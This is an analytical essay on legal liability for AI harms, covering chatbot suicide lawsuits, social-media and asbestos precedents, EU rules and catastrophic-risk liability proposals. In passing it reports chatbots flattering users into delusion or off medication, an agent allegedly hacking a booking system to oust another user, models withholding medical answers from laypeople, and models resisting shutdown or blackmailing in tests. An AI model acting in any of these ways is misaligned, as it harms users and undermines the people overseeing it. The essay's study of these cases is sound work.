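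The ruling has limited force because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and other courts need not follow the decision. The parties settled before a trial could test the claims. The judge also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, but she left the question open.

OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service". In October 2026 it told another federal court in Florida that ChatGPT could not be a product, much less a defective one (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The suits before that court concern a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. After the victims' side amended its claims, OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

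Persuading courts that AI is a product may help plaintiffs less than it seems. In design cases, courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the chatbot suits to depend on evidence about feasibility. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its model, and few standards currently exist for judging that.

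A claim can succeed even when it is hard to explain how a model works. Anat Lior, another law professor, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can reasonably infer that something was wrong with the car without examining its data.

### The suits against OpenAI

In February 2026 a California court began to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the plaintiffs' summary of eight of them. Five of the eight involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and in four the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a state criminal law against helping someone commit suicide. The plaintiffs' main complaint is that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to please its users, and that it therefore reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts that it should have challenged.

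The best-known plaintiffs are the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI replied that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Other suits concern a man who killed his mother and himself, and the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026.

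Most of the rulings so far have been procedural. In April a federal judge let the estate of the man who killed his mother continue its suit even though her estate had filed a similar one in state court (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). On 3 December another judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge killer's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI must pay for any of these deaths.

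At least eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety testing, among other things (Arab News, *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*). Such claims avoid much of the dispute over whether AI is a product or a service, because a company can deceive people about either.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that the developer or the user who instructs them should be liable. He was less sure who should pay when a tool does something that an innocent user could not have expected. In one Australian case, a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody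 else.

### Lessons from social media and tobacco

The main argument in the suits against OpenAI comes from litigation over social media. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Families who blamed Instagram or YouTube for harming their children therefore sued over the design of the services, including endless scrolling and constant notifications.

Earlier in 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta, liable and awarded one young plaintiff $6 million. The judge upheld the verdict on 9 June. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content the plaintiff saw, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

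Section 230 is probably even less useful to AI developers, because a chatbot's answers do not come from another user. The two lawmakers who wrote it said in 2023 that it does not cover generative AI, and Character Technologies did not try to use it as a defense against Garcia's lawsuit.

In August, a few days into a federal trial, Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion over ten years. It admitted no wrongdoing. Teenagers will be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent allows more, and most of both services will be closed to them by default from midnight to 6 am. But Meta can keep its recommendation algorithms and targeted advertising (Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?*). The payments will average at most $1.8 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, and Meta's share price rose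 slightly on the day of the announcement (Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*).

About $5.3 billion of the total is due only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and make comparable payments. Hindustan Times' *Meta's $18 billion settlement to close US lawsuit* argues that this gives Meta a reason to lobby its competitors to join, although Meta would have to pay more if they did. The clause makes more sense as protection for Meta, which pays the full amount only if teenagers can't escape its limits by switching to a rival. AI developers also worry about losing users to rivals if they adopt limits alone.

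Lawyers also compare the chatbot cases with those against tobacco companies. The George Mason University presentation *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) cites a Politico writer who called *Garcia* AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". Executives at the rating agency Moody's warned in Carrier Management that developers could face similar litigation if courts treat chatbots as products.

The cases are alike mainly in how lawyers pursue them. Lawyers gather many individual suits, search company files for what executives knew, and work alongside states that can demand money and restrictions. In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years and to stop aiming advertisements at young people.

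Proving harm was harder than this history suggests. Arnold & Porter note that evidence that smoking was generally risky did not establish what had made a particular smoker ill. In a chatbot case the plaintiff usually has the full conversation, but experts can still disagree about whether the person would have died without it. Defendants will point to earlier mental illness and other pressures.

### Europe's new product rules

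American courts are divided on whether product liability covers software, but a new European Union directive expressly includes it, and therefore AI systems. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and Axios expects it to make compensation for harm from defective commercial AI easier to obtain.

An injured person will have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as an injury. A company cannot use contract terms to escape liability to the victim. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

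The directive has limits. A company can generally defend itself by showing that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Claims usually expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear, which would still be too short for a typical case of mesothelioma. Nobody yet knows what European courts will consider a defect in a chatbot.

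### Google, teenagers and Mythos

Google's handling of its early chatbots is a common example of caution. The company announced LaMDA, a fluent conversational system, in May 2021 but did not release it to the public. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up if a chatbot gave false answers. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

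The law had not changed in those ten weeks, but Google now faced a popular competitor. If fear of lawsuits had contributed to the delay, it was too weak to outweigh that competition. Google also had another possible reason to delay, since a chatbot might damage its profitable search business. Its caution didn't keep the technology away from teenagers. Two of its engineers, frustrated that Google would not release their chatbot, left and founded Character Technologies, and Garcia later sued Google as well.

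The evidence that liability matters is stronger for changes that affect minors. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued it in August 2025. In November 2025, while facing Garcia's suit and several others, Character Technologies stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, though Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, later said that some of its protections did not work as intended.

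The companies said they made these changes to protect young people. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but the same deaths also led to alarming news reports and questions from legislators and regulators, so the companies might have made the changes without being sued. Meta's settlement is better evidence that liability had an effect, because the time limits are terms of a legal agreement, and state lawyers obtained them a week into a trial in which they were expected to seek nearly $200 billion.

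The timing of a product's withdrawal can also mislead. The family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o model coached her to stop taking her medication. OpenAI withdrew that model from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after she reportedly died. It cannot have been responding to her death, because nobody found her until the 14th (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). Critics had complained for months that GPT-4o was too agreeable, and others had already sued over it. OpenAI also had newer models to offer, so it gave up little by withdrawing this one.

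Anthropic's most prominent act of caution was to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws. It cited the model's hacking ability. No public evidence shows that fear of liability influenced the decision, though it may also have been a motive, since a company that released a tool it knew to be good at breaking into computers would struggle to argue in court that the break-ins were unforeseeable. Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

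### Why releases have not slowed

These precautions changed who could use a model, or how, but had little effect on the overall pace of development. By late October 2026 Anthropic had followed its Opus 4.7 model with Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5. It told investors that its models might advance so quickly that it could not adequately evaluate or safeguard them. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also expects to fall behind its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

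The money at stake helps to explain this. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If delaying a new model by a month cost it a tenth of that, or about $1.7 billion, the delay would have to prevent about 170 awards of $10 million each to save as much in damages. Unlike DuPont with implants, a developer cannot leave its market cheaply, so it has much more reason to change the features that lawyers attack and keep selling.

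Developers have also tried to limit their liability through politics. In 2024 they fought a California bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state's attorney general sue if a developer of the most advanced models failed to take reasonable care and somebody was killed or injured. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who opposed the bill, compared a model to an electric motor, whose maker cannot know whether a customer will put it in a blender or a bomb. The governor vetoed the bill.

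Ng's comparison would put developers in the position of DuPont, which courts excused because Vitek had designed the jaw disc. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* replies that most people use a chatbot in an app from the company that built and controls it. That seems right for ChatGPT, where OpenAI makes both the model and the app, and so fills the roles of both DuPont and Vitek. Ng's argument is stronger when another business has substantially altered a model.

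### Withholding medical answers

In a poll by The Argument, 75 percent of American voters wanted to hold chatbots that give medical advice to the same legal standards as doctors. The magazine warns that developers would respond by making their models refuse medical questions, even though chatbots have saved lives by telling people to go to the emergency room.

David Gringras, a public health researcher and lawyer, argues that models already withhold too much. In *Defensive AI* he describes a woman with headaches, narrowing vision and unexplained weight loss, which together suggest a pituitary tumour. A chatbot tells her that headaches are common and screens strain the eyes. When a doctor asks about the same symptoms, it names the tumour and recommends an urgent scan. Gringras reports finding this kind of difference in a test of six leading models.

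Lawsuits could encourage such vagueness because some victims are much easier to identify than others. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about worrying symptoms. Full answers send 1,000 of them to a doctor in time but lead ten to do something harmful. Those ten have a transcript of bad advice to show a court. If the chatbot gives vague answers, the same 1,000 people are treated too late, but few of them will suspect that a better answer was available. Vague answers therefore reduce the company's risk of being sued even though they leave the public much worse off.

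Gringras thinks that developers have misjudged even their own legal risk. A company that starts to help someone can be liable for doing it carelessly, and false reassurance may stop a patient from seeing a doctor. A lawyer could ask the model the patient's question again, worded as a doctor would word it, and show the court what the patient wasn't told. The fuller answer would also prove that a safer design was feasible.

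But he offers little evidence that fear of lawsuits caused the vagueness. Developers may instead worry that an untrained person will panic or misunderstand a diagnosis. They are also not avoiding medicine altogether. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a dedicated service for medical questions, in January 2026, five months after the Raines sued.

Wan's parents want the law to have the opposite effect. They argue that OpenAI should have prohibited prescription advice, as it did the copying of copyrighted text. A narrow rule against helping users plan to stop epilepsy medicine without supervision would have protected Wan, with little loss to other patients. A ban on all discussion of prescriptions would also prevent a chatbot from warning someone that suddenly stopping such a drug can be fatal.

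### Reasons not to know

Liability can also give companies a reason not to look for risks. *Safer not to know?* (Alexander, Smith and Ivanek, 2023) studies this problem among food companies. A camera that a farm buys to find weeds may also reveal animal droppings near the crop. If the farm ignores the pictures and somebody falls ill, the pictures become evidence that the farm knew of the danger.

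Suppose the camera saves $60,000 a year in labour, but acting on its pictures costs $90,000 a year in discarded vegetables. The contamination causes $300,000 of illness a year, of which the farm pays only $10,000 on average because few patients can trace the source. Buying the camera and acting on the pictures would leave the farm $20,000 a year worse off, though society would gain $270,000. Buying it and ignoring the pictures could be ruinous in court, so the farm's cheapest choice is to have no camera.

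The researchers interviewed 66 people, most of them academics or staff at an institute that develops AI for the food industry. Only a few raised this problem, although the interviews suggested that lawyers sometimes advise clients against adopting such tools. The study could not measure how often that happens. Some larger companies apparently collect as much information as they can instead, to protect their brands.

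Alexander and colleagues discuss several remedies. Courts could presume that a company was careless if it failed to use a tool that would have revealed the danger, so that remaining ignorant would expose it to liability. They also suggest letting the data expire, or blurring it enough to give companies "plausible deniability". Companies might then buy more cameras, but injured people would lose the evidence they need. Asbestos manufacturers left surveys unpublished, which is a reason not to make that kind of secrecy easier.

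A safety test is an AI developer's equivalent of the camera. If a company finds before release that its model encourages one suicidal user in 10,000, a plaintiff's lawyer may later show that result to a jury. David Sacks applied the same reasoning to directors in his remark about insurance. Directors' policies often exclude problems they knew about and did not declare when they bought the cover. But a director who avoids written warnings for that reason is easier to sue for failing to supervise the company. Sacks was describing a possibility, and there seems to be no public case of an insurer refusing a claim on these grounds.

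Public promises carry a similar risk. Some plaintiffs argue that AI companies took on a duty to protect users by setting up safety teams and advertising their concern for users' wellbeing. Courts have not accepted a broad version of this argument. Wan's parents also rely on the rulebook that OpenAI publishes for its models, which gives medical advice weaker protection than copyright. If OpenAI had kept its rules private, their lawyers would have needed a court's help to see them.

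Arnold & Porter advises AI companies to be disciplined in their public statements but to keep fuller internal records of why they made each safety decision. In the firm's experience, documents without that context often do more damage in court than the design itself. This advice encourages a company to look into problems, provided it can show a sensible response.

Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defect whether or not it knew of the danger, so it has more reason to find the problem first than it would under negligence. The European directive moves in this direction because its defence depends on what anyone could have discovered at the time, not on what the company chose to investigate. American courts can do something similar by treating a failure to test as negligent.

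Developers are still willing to look for problems with their products. Anthropic told investors that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail, behaviour that its own researchers had already found in tests and published. The Tumbler Ridge case is a harder test of that willingness because it involves an actual user. OpenAI banned the killer's first account for violent content in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, but did not tell the police. She then opened a second account. The victims' families can now argue that OpenAI had a warning, which they could not do if it had never monitored her conversations.

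After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised to refer more threats to the police and to get better at detecting banned users who return (Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). Public anger would have made it very hard to defend cutting back on monitoring instead. A company deciding quietly whether to run a new test, before anyone has been hurt, is under much less pressure.

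## Where the comparisons with artificial intelligence hold and where they fail

Insurers and lawyers mostly compare AI with cyberattacks, social media and tobacco. The comparison with asbestos comes mainly from critics of AI. Two of the best known, Jonathan Zittrain and Cory Doctorow, are concerned about different dangers, and neither is mainly concerned about lawsuits.

### What Zittrain and Doctorow mean

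Zittrain compared machine learning to asbestos in June 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said it had spread everywhere without anyone deliberately installing it, and that people might regret its hidden effects only when it was "too hard to get it all out" (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). He was thinking of systems that recognise images or predict illness. They often give correct answers that nobody can explain, so nobody knows when they will fail. Students at MIT changed a few pixels in a photograph of a cat, and Google's software identified it with certainty as guacamole. A year later the Berkman Klein Center (2020) quoted a narrower version of his claim, that AI in health care could be like asbestos if "done wrong".

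Zittrain calls the use of unexplained answers "intellectual debt". Medicine has long relied on such answers. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. He accepts that this debt can be worth taking on, but worries that a hospital will build a model into a larger system, forget about it, and dismiss the people who used to check its answers.

This hazard comparison works well for software that nobody maintains. But the students found the fault in the image software by experiment, and anyone with access to it could repeat their test in minutes. Merewether could measure the harm from asbestos only after workers had fallen ill.

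Doctorow's comparison is about money and work, and he dismisses fears of superintelligence. Pluralistic's *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), a post on his blog, calls AI "the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society". He expects employers to replace workers with AI that cannot do their jobs. He thinks the AI will disappear when investors stop paying for the models, and the workers will already have gone. In January 2026, Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* extended the argument to software. Programs need repairs whenever the systems around them change, so a company that generates far more code also creates far more repair work. He predicts millions of jobs in "digital asbestos removal".

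Doctorow uses "liability" to mean a future cost, not a legal duty to pay for harm. His argument also compares hazards, but it takes little from the asbestos case except the expense of removal. People who lose their jobs to a bad chatbot can rarely sue its developer.

Some of his evidence is out of date. In 2025 he cited an estimate that the whole AI industry was earning $45 billion a year, and called even that inflated. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $67 billion a year, although revenue is not profit. He also wrote that if a company splits a task among a couple of dozen AI agents, each 95 percent reliable, the chance of success "rounds to zero", but for 24 agents it is about 29 percent, and higher if they check one another's work.

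His point about maintenance is stronger, since code that nobody understands is expensive to change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But AI can also help with the repairs, whereas asbestos products were no help in removing asbestos. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, cites Anthropic's statement that one of its models found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system.

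### The earlier cases side by side

AI resembles different precedents in different respects:

| Case | Delay before harm | Proof of cause | What companies knew | Correlation of losses | Ability to pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 15 to 40 years | Strong for mesothelioma, disputed for smokers' lung cancer | A great deal, some of it hidden | High, across most industries | At least 73 bankruptcies by 2004 | Real hazard; companies still paying |
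| Jaw implants | A few years | Strong against the disc, weak against its supplier | Published doubts, which Vitek disputed | High for one device | Vitek no, DuPont yes | Real hazard; suppliers left the market |
| Carbon nanotubes | Unknown, perhaps decades | Good animal evidence for some types | Mostly published research | Possible | Untested | Workplace precautions; hardly any lawsuits |
| Mobile phones | No harm shown | Weak | Disputed in court | Very high if phones were harmful | Untested | No sign of a large hazard |
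| Nuclear power | Immediate, or decades for cancer | Easier with good radiation records | A public estimate of the worst case | High around one site | About $16.3 billion under the cap | No American catastrophe |
| Whooping cough vaccine | Days | Weak for brain damage | Fevers and convulsions | High, with few makers | Uncertain before the 1986 law | Fear largely mistaken; supply recovered |
| AI | Minutes to years | Strong with chat records, weak for diffuse harm | A great deal, much of it published | Potentially high, with few models | Good for ordinary lawsuits, poor for catastrophes | Undecided |

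The choice of precedent can influence policy. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who has catalogued dozens of analogies for AI, argues that these comparisons affect which problems people notice and which laws they think apply. Someone who starts from nuclear power will probably think of inspections and a liability cap, while someone who starts from asbestos will think of hidden company files and bankrupt manufacturers.

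In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues describe a disagreement about how closely to follow such precedents. Some writers would apply the controls used in dangerous industries to AI with only small changes. Others have found that methods from aviation and medical devices reveal problems in AI systems, but work only if companies keep monitoring the systems after release. Kierans and colleagues prefer to match each legal tool to a particular kind of harm.

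Tran sorts risks by their complexity and the time available to respond. When a chatbot wrongly linked an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal, the harm involved one victim and an identifiable false statement. Private insurers can learn to price such cases. An AI error that set off a financial crisis would be complex and fast, and governments would need to act together within days. Gradual damage to a country's culture or environment would be complex and slow, and insurers have never covered that kind of loss well.

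### Fast harms and slow ones

The chatbots that families are now suing over are only a few years old. This makes AI less risky for insurers than asbestos was. If most claims arrive soon after the harm, an insurer that adds an exclusion this year can avoid most new losses next year. The insurers of asbestos manufacturers were still bound by policies they had sold decades earlier.

Some harms from AI may be slow to appear, however. Children might learn less if chatbots do their homework, or doctors might lose skills that they no longer practise. Researchers measuring these effects would face a version of the problem that misled researchers in asbestos factories. Suppose a study follows 5,000 pupils for six years and finds that heavy users of a chatbot write badly. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times, and it can truthfully say that the study describes a product it no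 longer sells. Asbestos managers could likewise say that evidence of harm from the dust of the years before 1933 described conditions that no longer existed.

One advantage researchers have with AI is that they can put old questions to a new model overnight and see whether it still gives the same bad advice. This test can detect errors in single answers, but it cannot show how relying on a model for six years affects a child.

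### Tracing a harm to a model

A diagnosis of mesothelioma indicates exposure to asbestos, but an insulator had usually breathed fibres from several manufacturers' products and could not show which product had made him ill. Ramakrishnan points out that the ordinary standard of proof would have defeated many such claims, and that American courts relaxed it radically. Judges could also relax it for people harmed by AI.

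When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can keep a record of every conversation, which is better evidence than asbestos victims had. The developer has no such record if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then run a private copy. If criminals use such a copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which model the criminals used. Ramakrishnan notes that the need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to prefer publishing the weights, the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, the developer must weigh this advantage against the risk that a jury will find the release careless. Strict liability applies whether or not the developer was careless, so only the difficulty of tracing the harm affects how much it expects to pay.

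Even with a full record, a plaintiff who relies on negligence must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a safety test that would have caught a certain fault four times in ten, and the fault injures someone. The test would more likely than not have missed the fault, so under the ordinary rule the victim loses. The developer could skip the test for every model and never pay damages. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that this justifies strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already have a way to deal with this problem. In a well-known medical case, *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court let the judge infer that a careless act had caused an injury because it had made that kind of injury more likely.

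Harms that arise from interactions between systems are harder to deal with. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to set their prices. The first program priced slightly below the second, and the second priced about 27 percent above the first. Together they raised the price of a biology book above $1.7 million, even though each program worked as its owner intended. If thousands of AI agents interact in a similar way and somebody is hurt, a court may struggle to find a careless party or even a defective product.

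Diffuse harm from artificial intelligence would be hard to trace in individual cases, just as a small increase in brain tumours among phone users would be. A model might slightly worsen millions of decisions without being the probable cause of any particular person's loss. Lawsuits would then do little to make the developer careful, however large the total harm.

### Publishing a danger and releasing the model

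AI development has continued despite warnings, as asbestos production did, but many of the warnings about AI come from the companies developing it. Asbestos manufacturers kept medical surveys private, while AI developers publish many of their own alarming test results, and Anthropic repeated some of them to investors in its prospectus.

Disclosing a model's faults helps people who can act on the information. A hospital can refuse to buy the model, but a patient whose records leak because some other company used it had no chance to refuse.

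A company also weakens its legal defence when it publicly discloses a danger. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour had been impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions. He thinks a company that released a model knowing it could not control the danger would risk punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment.

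A developer also cannot excuse its conduct by pointing out that its competitors behave the same way. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court blamed a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio, although most tugs did not have one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a court might expect an AI company to follow a voluntary safety standard that most of the industry ignores.

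The present openness may not last, because the law does little to require it. Ramakrishnan notes that regulators can demand tests or information from makers of cars and chemicals, which partly offsets the companies' fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. But the law caps financial penalties at $1 million, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). A company that feared a billion-dollar lawsuit might decide that staying silent would cost less.

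Reports can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, which found that officials and companies followed procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". A developer could likewise publish a long safety report and still release a model whose faults it does not know how to fix.

### Whether a model can be withdrawn

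If a fault appears in a hosted model, its developer can stop further harm much faster than any asbestos company could. The developer can switch the model off in a day, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from its consumer app. Asbestos remains in a school's walls after the school bans it.

Customers may find it harder to stop using a model. A bank that has rebuilt its fraud checks around one may no longer employ anyone who can do the work without it. Ordinary software already creates this kind of dependence. In 2012 a failed routine update at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments while the bank spent days repairing its records. Zittrain's remark about getting it all out applies to these dependent systems even when the model is easy to remove.

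A developer cannot withdraw published weights. It can delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it cannot find every copy or make strangers destroy theirs. The same is true of stolen weights. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability would not cover harm from stolen weights, because the developer never sold or distributed them, but that a court could still find that the developer had guarded them negligently. Negligence could also cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

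Restricting a powerful model therefore delays the spread of its abilities, but perhaps not for long. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April 2026 that openly available Chinese models would match the hacking ability of the company's newest model within a year and a half. An open release may also do more good than harm if defenders use the model to repair their systems faster than criminals can attack them, but nobody has yet measured this well.

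### A loss larger than the company

The largest AI developers could pay for most of the injuries that people have sued over so far, but not for some of the disasters their own researchers discuss.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can spend $3 billion to eliminate a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. Without the precaution, its expected liability is $5 billion, so taking it saves money for both the company and society.

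Now suppose the risk is a 0.05 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, so the precaution is an even better bargain than before. But the company can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth, which makes it judgment-proof against 95 percent of the damage. Its own expected loss is $0.5 billion, so it does not spend the $3 billion.

According to an essay in Noema, the general problem is that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, making it larger costs the owners nothing more. Executives have other reasons to avoid killing people, including their consciences and their own safety, and these may matter more than the financial calculation. But liability is supposed to deter companies whose executives are not especially conscientious.

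Financial trouble can weaken the incentive further. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has caused a ruinous accident and is waiting for the courts to decide what it owes. If the $1 trillion company expects to pay $900 billion, its owners have only $100 billion left to protect. A new project with a 1 percent chance of destroying the company now costs them $1 billion on average instead of $10 billion. They may gamble on a dangerous but profitable model in the hope that it earns enough for the company to survive.

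### Damages for near-disasters

AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, sets out Weil's answer to this problem. Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, or collect $20 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. Weil would therefore make developers pay earlier, when a model causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. The court would add punitive damages for the danger the developer created by releasing the model. The award would be larger if preventing the small accident would also have helped to prevent the large one. Under such a rule, a court might have charged the owner of Three Mile Island for how much worse the accident could have been.

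Suppose the flaw in the example above also has a 5 percent chance of causing a small accident, with $10 million of damage, before it can cause a catastrophe. If the court adds $200 billion in punitive damages, which the company can pay, the 5 percent risk costs the company $10 billion on average. It then has a good reason to spend $3 billion on the precaution. The method fails if disasters happen without warning. If the small accident is no more likely than the catastrophe, even an award that takes everything the company owns adds only $0.5 billion to its expected costs.

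The law would have to change a great deal to allow the punitive award in this example, which is 20,000 times the compensation. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation are likely to be constitutional.

Juries would also have to estimate probabilities on which experts disagree. In one of Weil's examples, a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm from the first risk is $1 billion. The expected harm from the second is $80 billion, even if the jury counts only the eight billion people now alive. If the jury thinks the chance of extinction is ten times smaller, the total falls from $81 billion to $9 billion.

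Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as their errors don't lean in one direction, because companies respond to the average award. That is reasonable for small awards. But when awards are very large, bankruptcy limits what a company pays if the jury's estimate is too high and doesn't raise what it pays if the estimate is too low, so the errors would not fully cancel out.

A clear strength of the proposal is that it does not require the government to know how to make AI safe. A developer that feared a huge damages award might delay a release for six months until its researchers had better tools for examining the model, even if no regulator had thought of requiring this. Weil does not oppose regulation, but he wants any new safety law to state explicitly that companies can still be sued.

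### Negligence or strict liability

Weil argues that strict liability suits advanced AI better than negligence because a developer may take every known precaution and still release a dangerous model. Courts applying negligence usually ask whether the company should have done something more carefully. He thinks they have little to say when the mistake was releasing the model at all.

Ramakrishnan disagrees. Courts do find that some products were too dangerous to sell, and he doubts that a jury would excuse an AI company because nobody knew how to make its model safe. He also worries that strict liability would discourage useful releases. Suppose a model helps criminals do an extra $1 billion of damage but helps defenders prevent $3 billion. Under strict liability, the developer might have to pay for the $1 billion but would receive little of the $3 billion it saved others. A jury applying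 negligence could instead decide that the release was reasonable.

He also argues that the prospect of bankruptcy can make negligence a better deterrent than strict liability. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 percent chance of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care, in which case it would keep its assets.

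This is a real advantage for negligence, but Ramakrishnan overstates it in a second example. A company with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 percent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, and could reduce that chance to 0.1 percent by spending $200 million. He says that negligence gives it a significant incentive to do so. But the company's expected loss is only $100 million, or 2 percent of $5 billion, so even a guarantee of winning in court would not justify the expense. Similarly, in the $20 trillion case, such a guarantee would be worth $0.5 billion, while the precaution costs $3 billion. Negligence can encourage a precaution only when the precaution costs less than the company's own expected loss.

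Ramakrishnan's conclusion does not depend on that example. He thinks no liability rule can deal adequately with losses larger than a company can pay, and that every such rule gives companies some reason not to investigate. He therefore wants the law to require developers to look for and reduce dangers, with independent inspectors checking their work before anyone is hurt.

Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, is more sceptical of lawsuits. He opposes expansive liability partly because courts would make AI policy case by case, with results that developers could not predict. He has proposed that developers who accept oversight by licensed private bodies should be protected from suits over their customers' misuse. This would give developers less reason to avoid testing, but victims of misuse would lose a defendant who could pay, and the private bodies might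 compete by being lenient. Ball and Ramakrishnan still agree on much, and in a joint 2025 paper they argued that a chief task of regulation is to help the public and policymakers understand how large the risks are.

### Insurers as inspectors

Trout proposes that insurers do some of a regulator's work. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for a defined class of very serious AI accidents, and the law would require them to insure against that liability. He argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Insurance premiums would make them pay for the risk every year, even if an optimistic executive would otherwise ignore a distant loss.

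He also addresses the poor record of cyber insurers, who competed for customers by asking few questions. He argues that the risk would be too large for any one insurer, so insurers would have to form a pool, like the one for nuclear power. The pool's members could pay for safety research without worrying that a competitor would copy it, and developers could not switch to a more lenient insurer.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw on the history of cyber insurance to doubt that making developers pay for harm is the best route to safety. An article in Tech Policy Press is more hopeful, noting that nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) a normal requirement. Both accounts may be right. A second login step is cheap, and an insurer can easily ask whether a customer uses one, but nobody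 has an equally simple test for whether an advanced AI model is dangerous.

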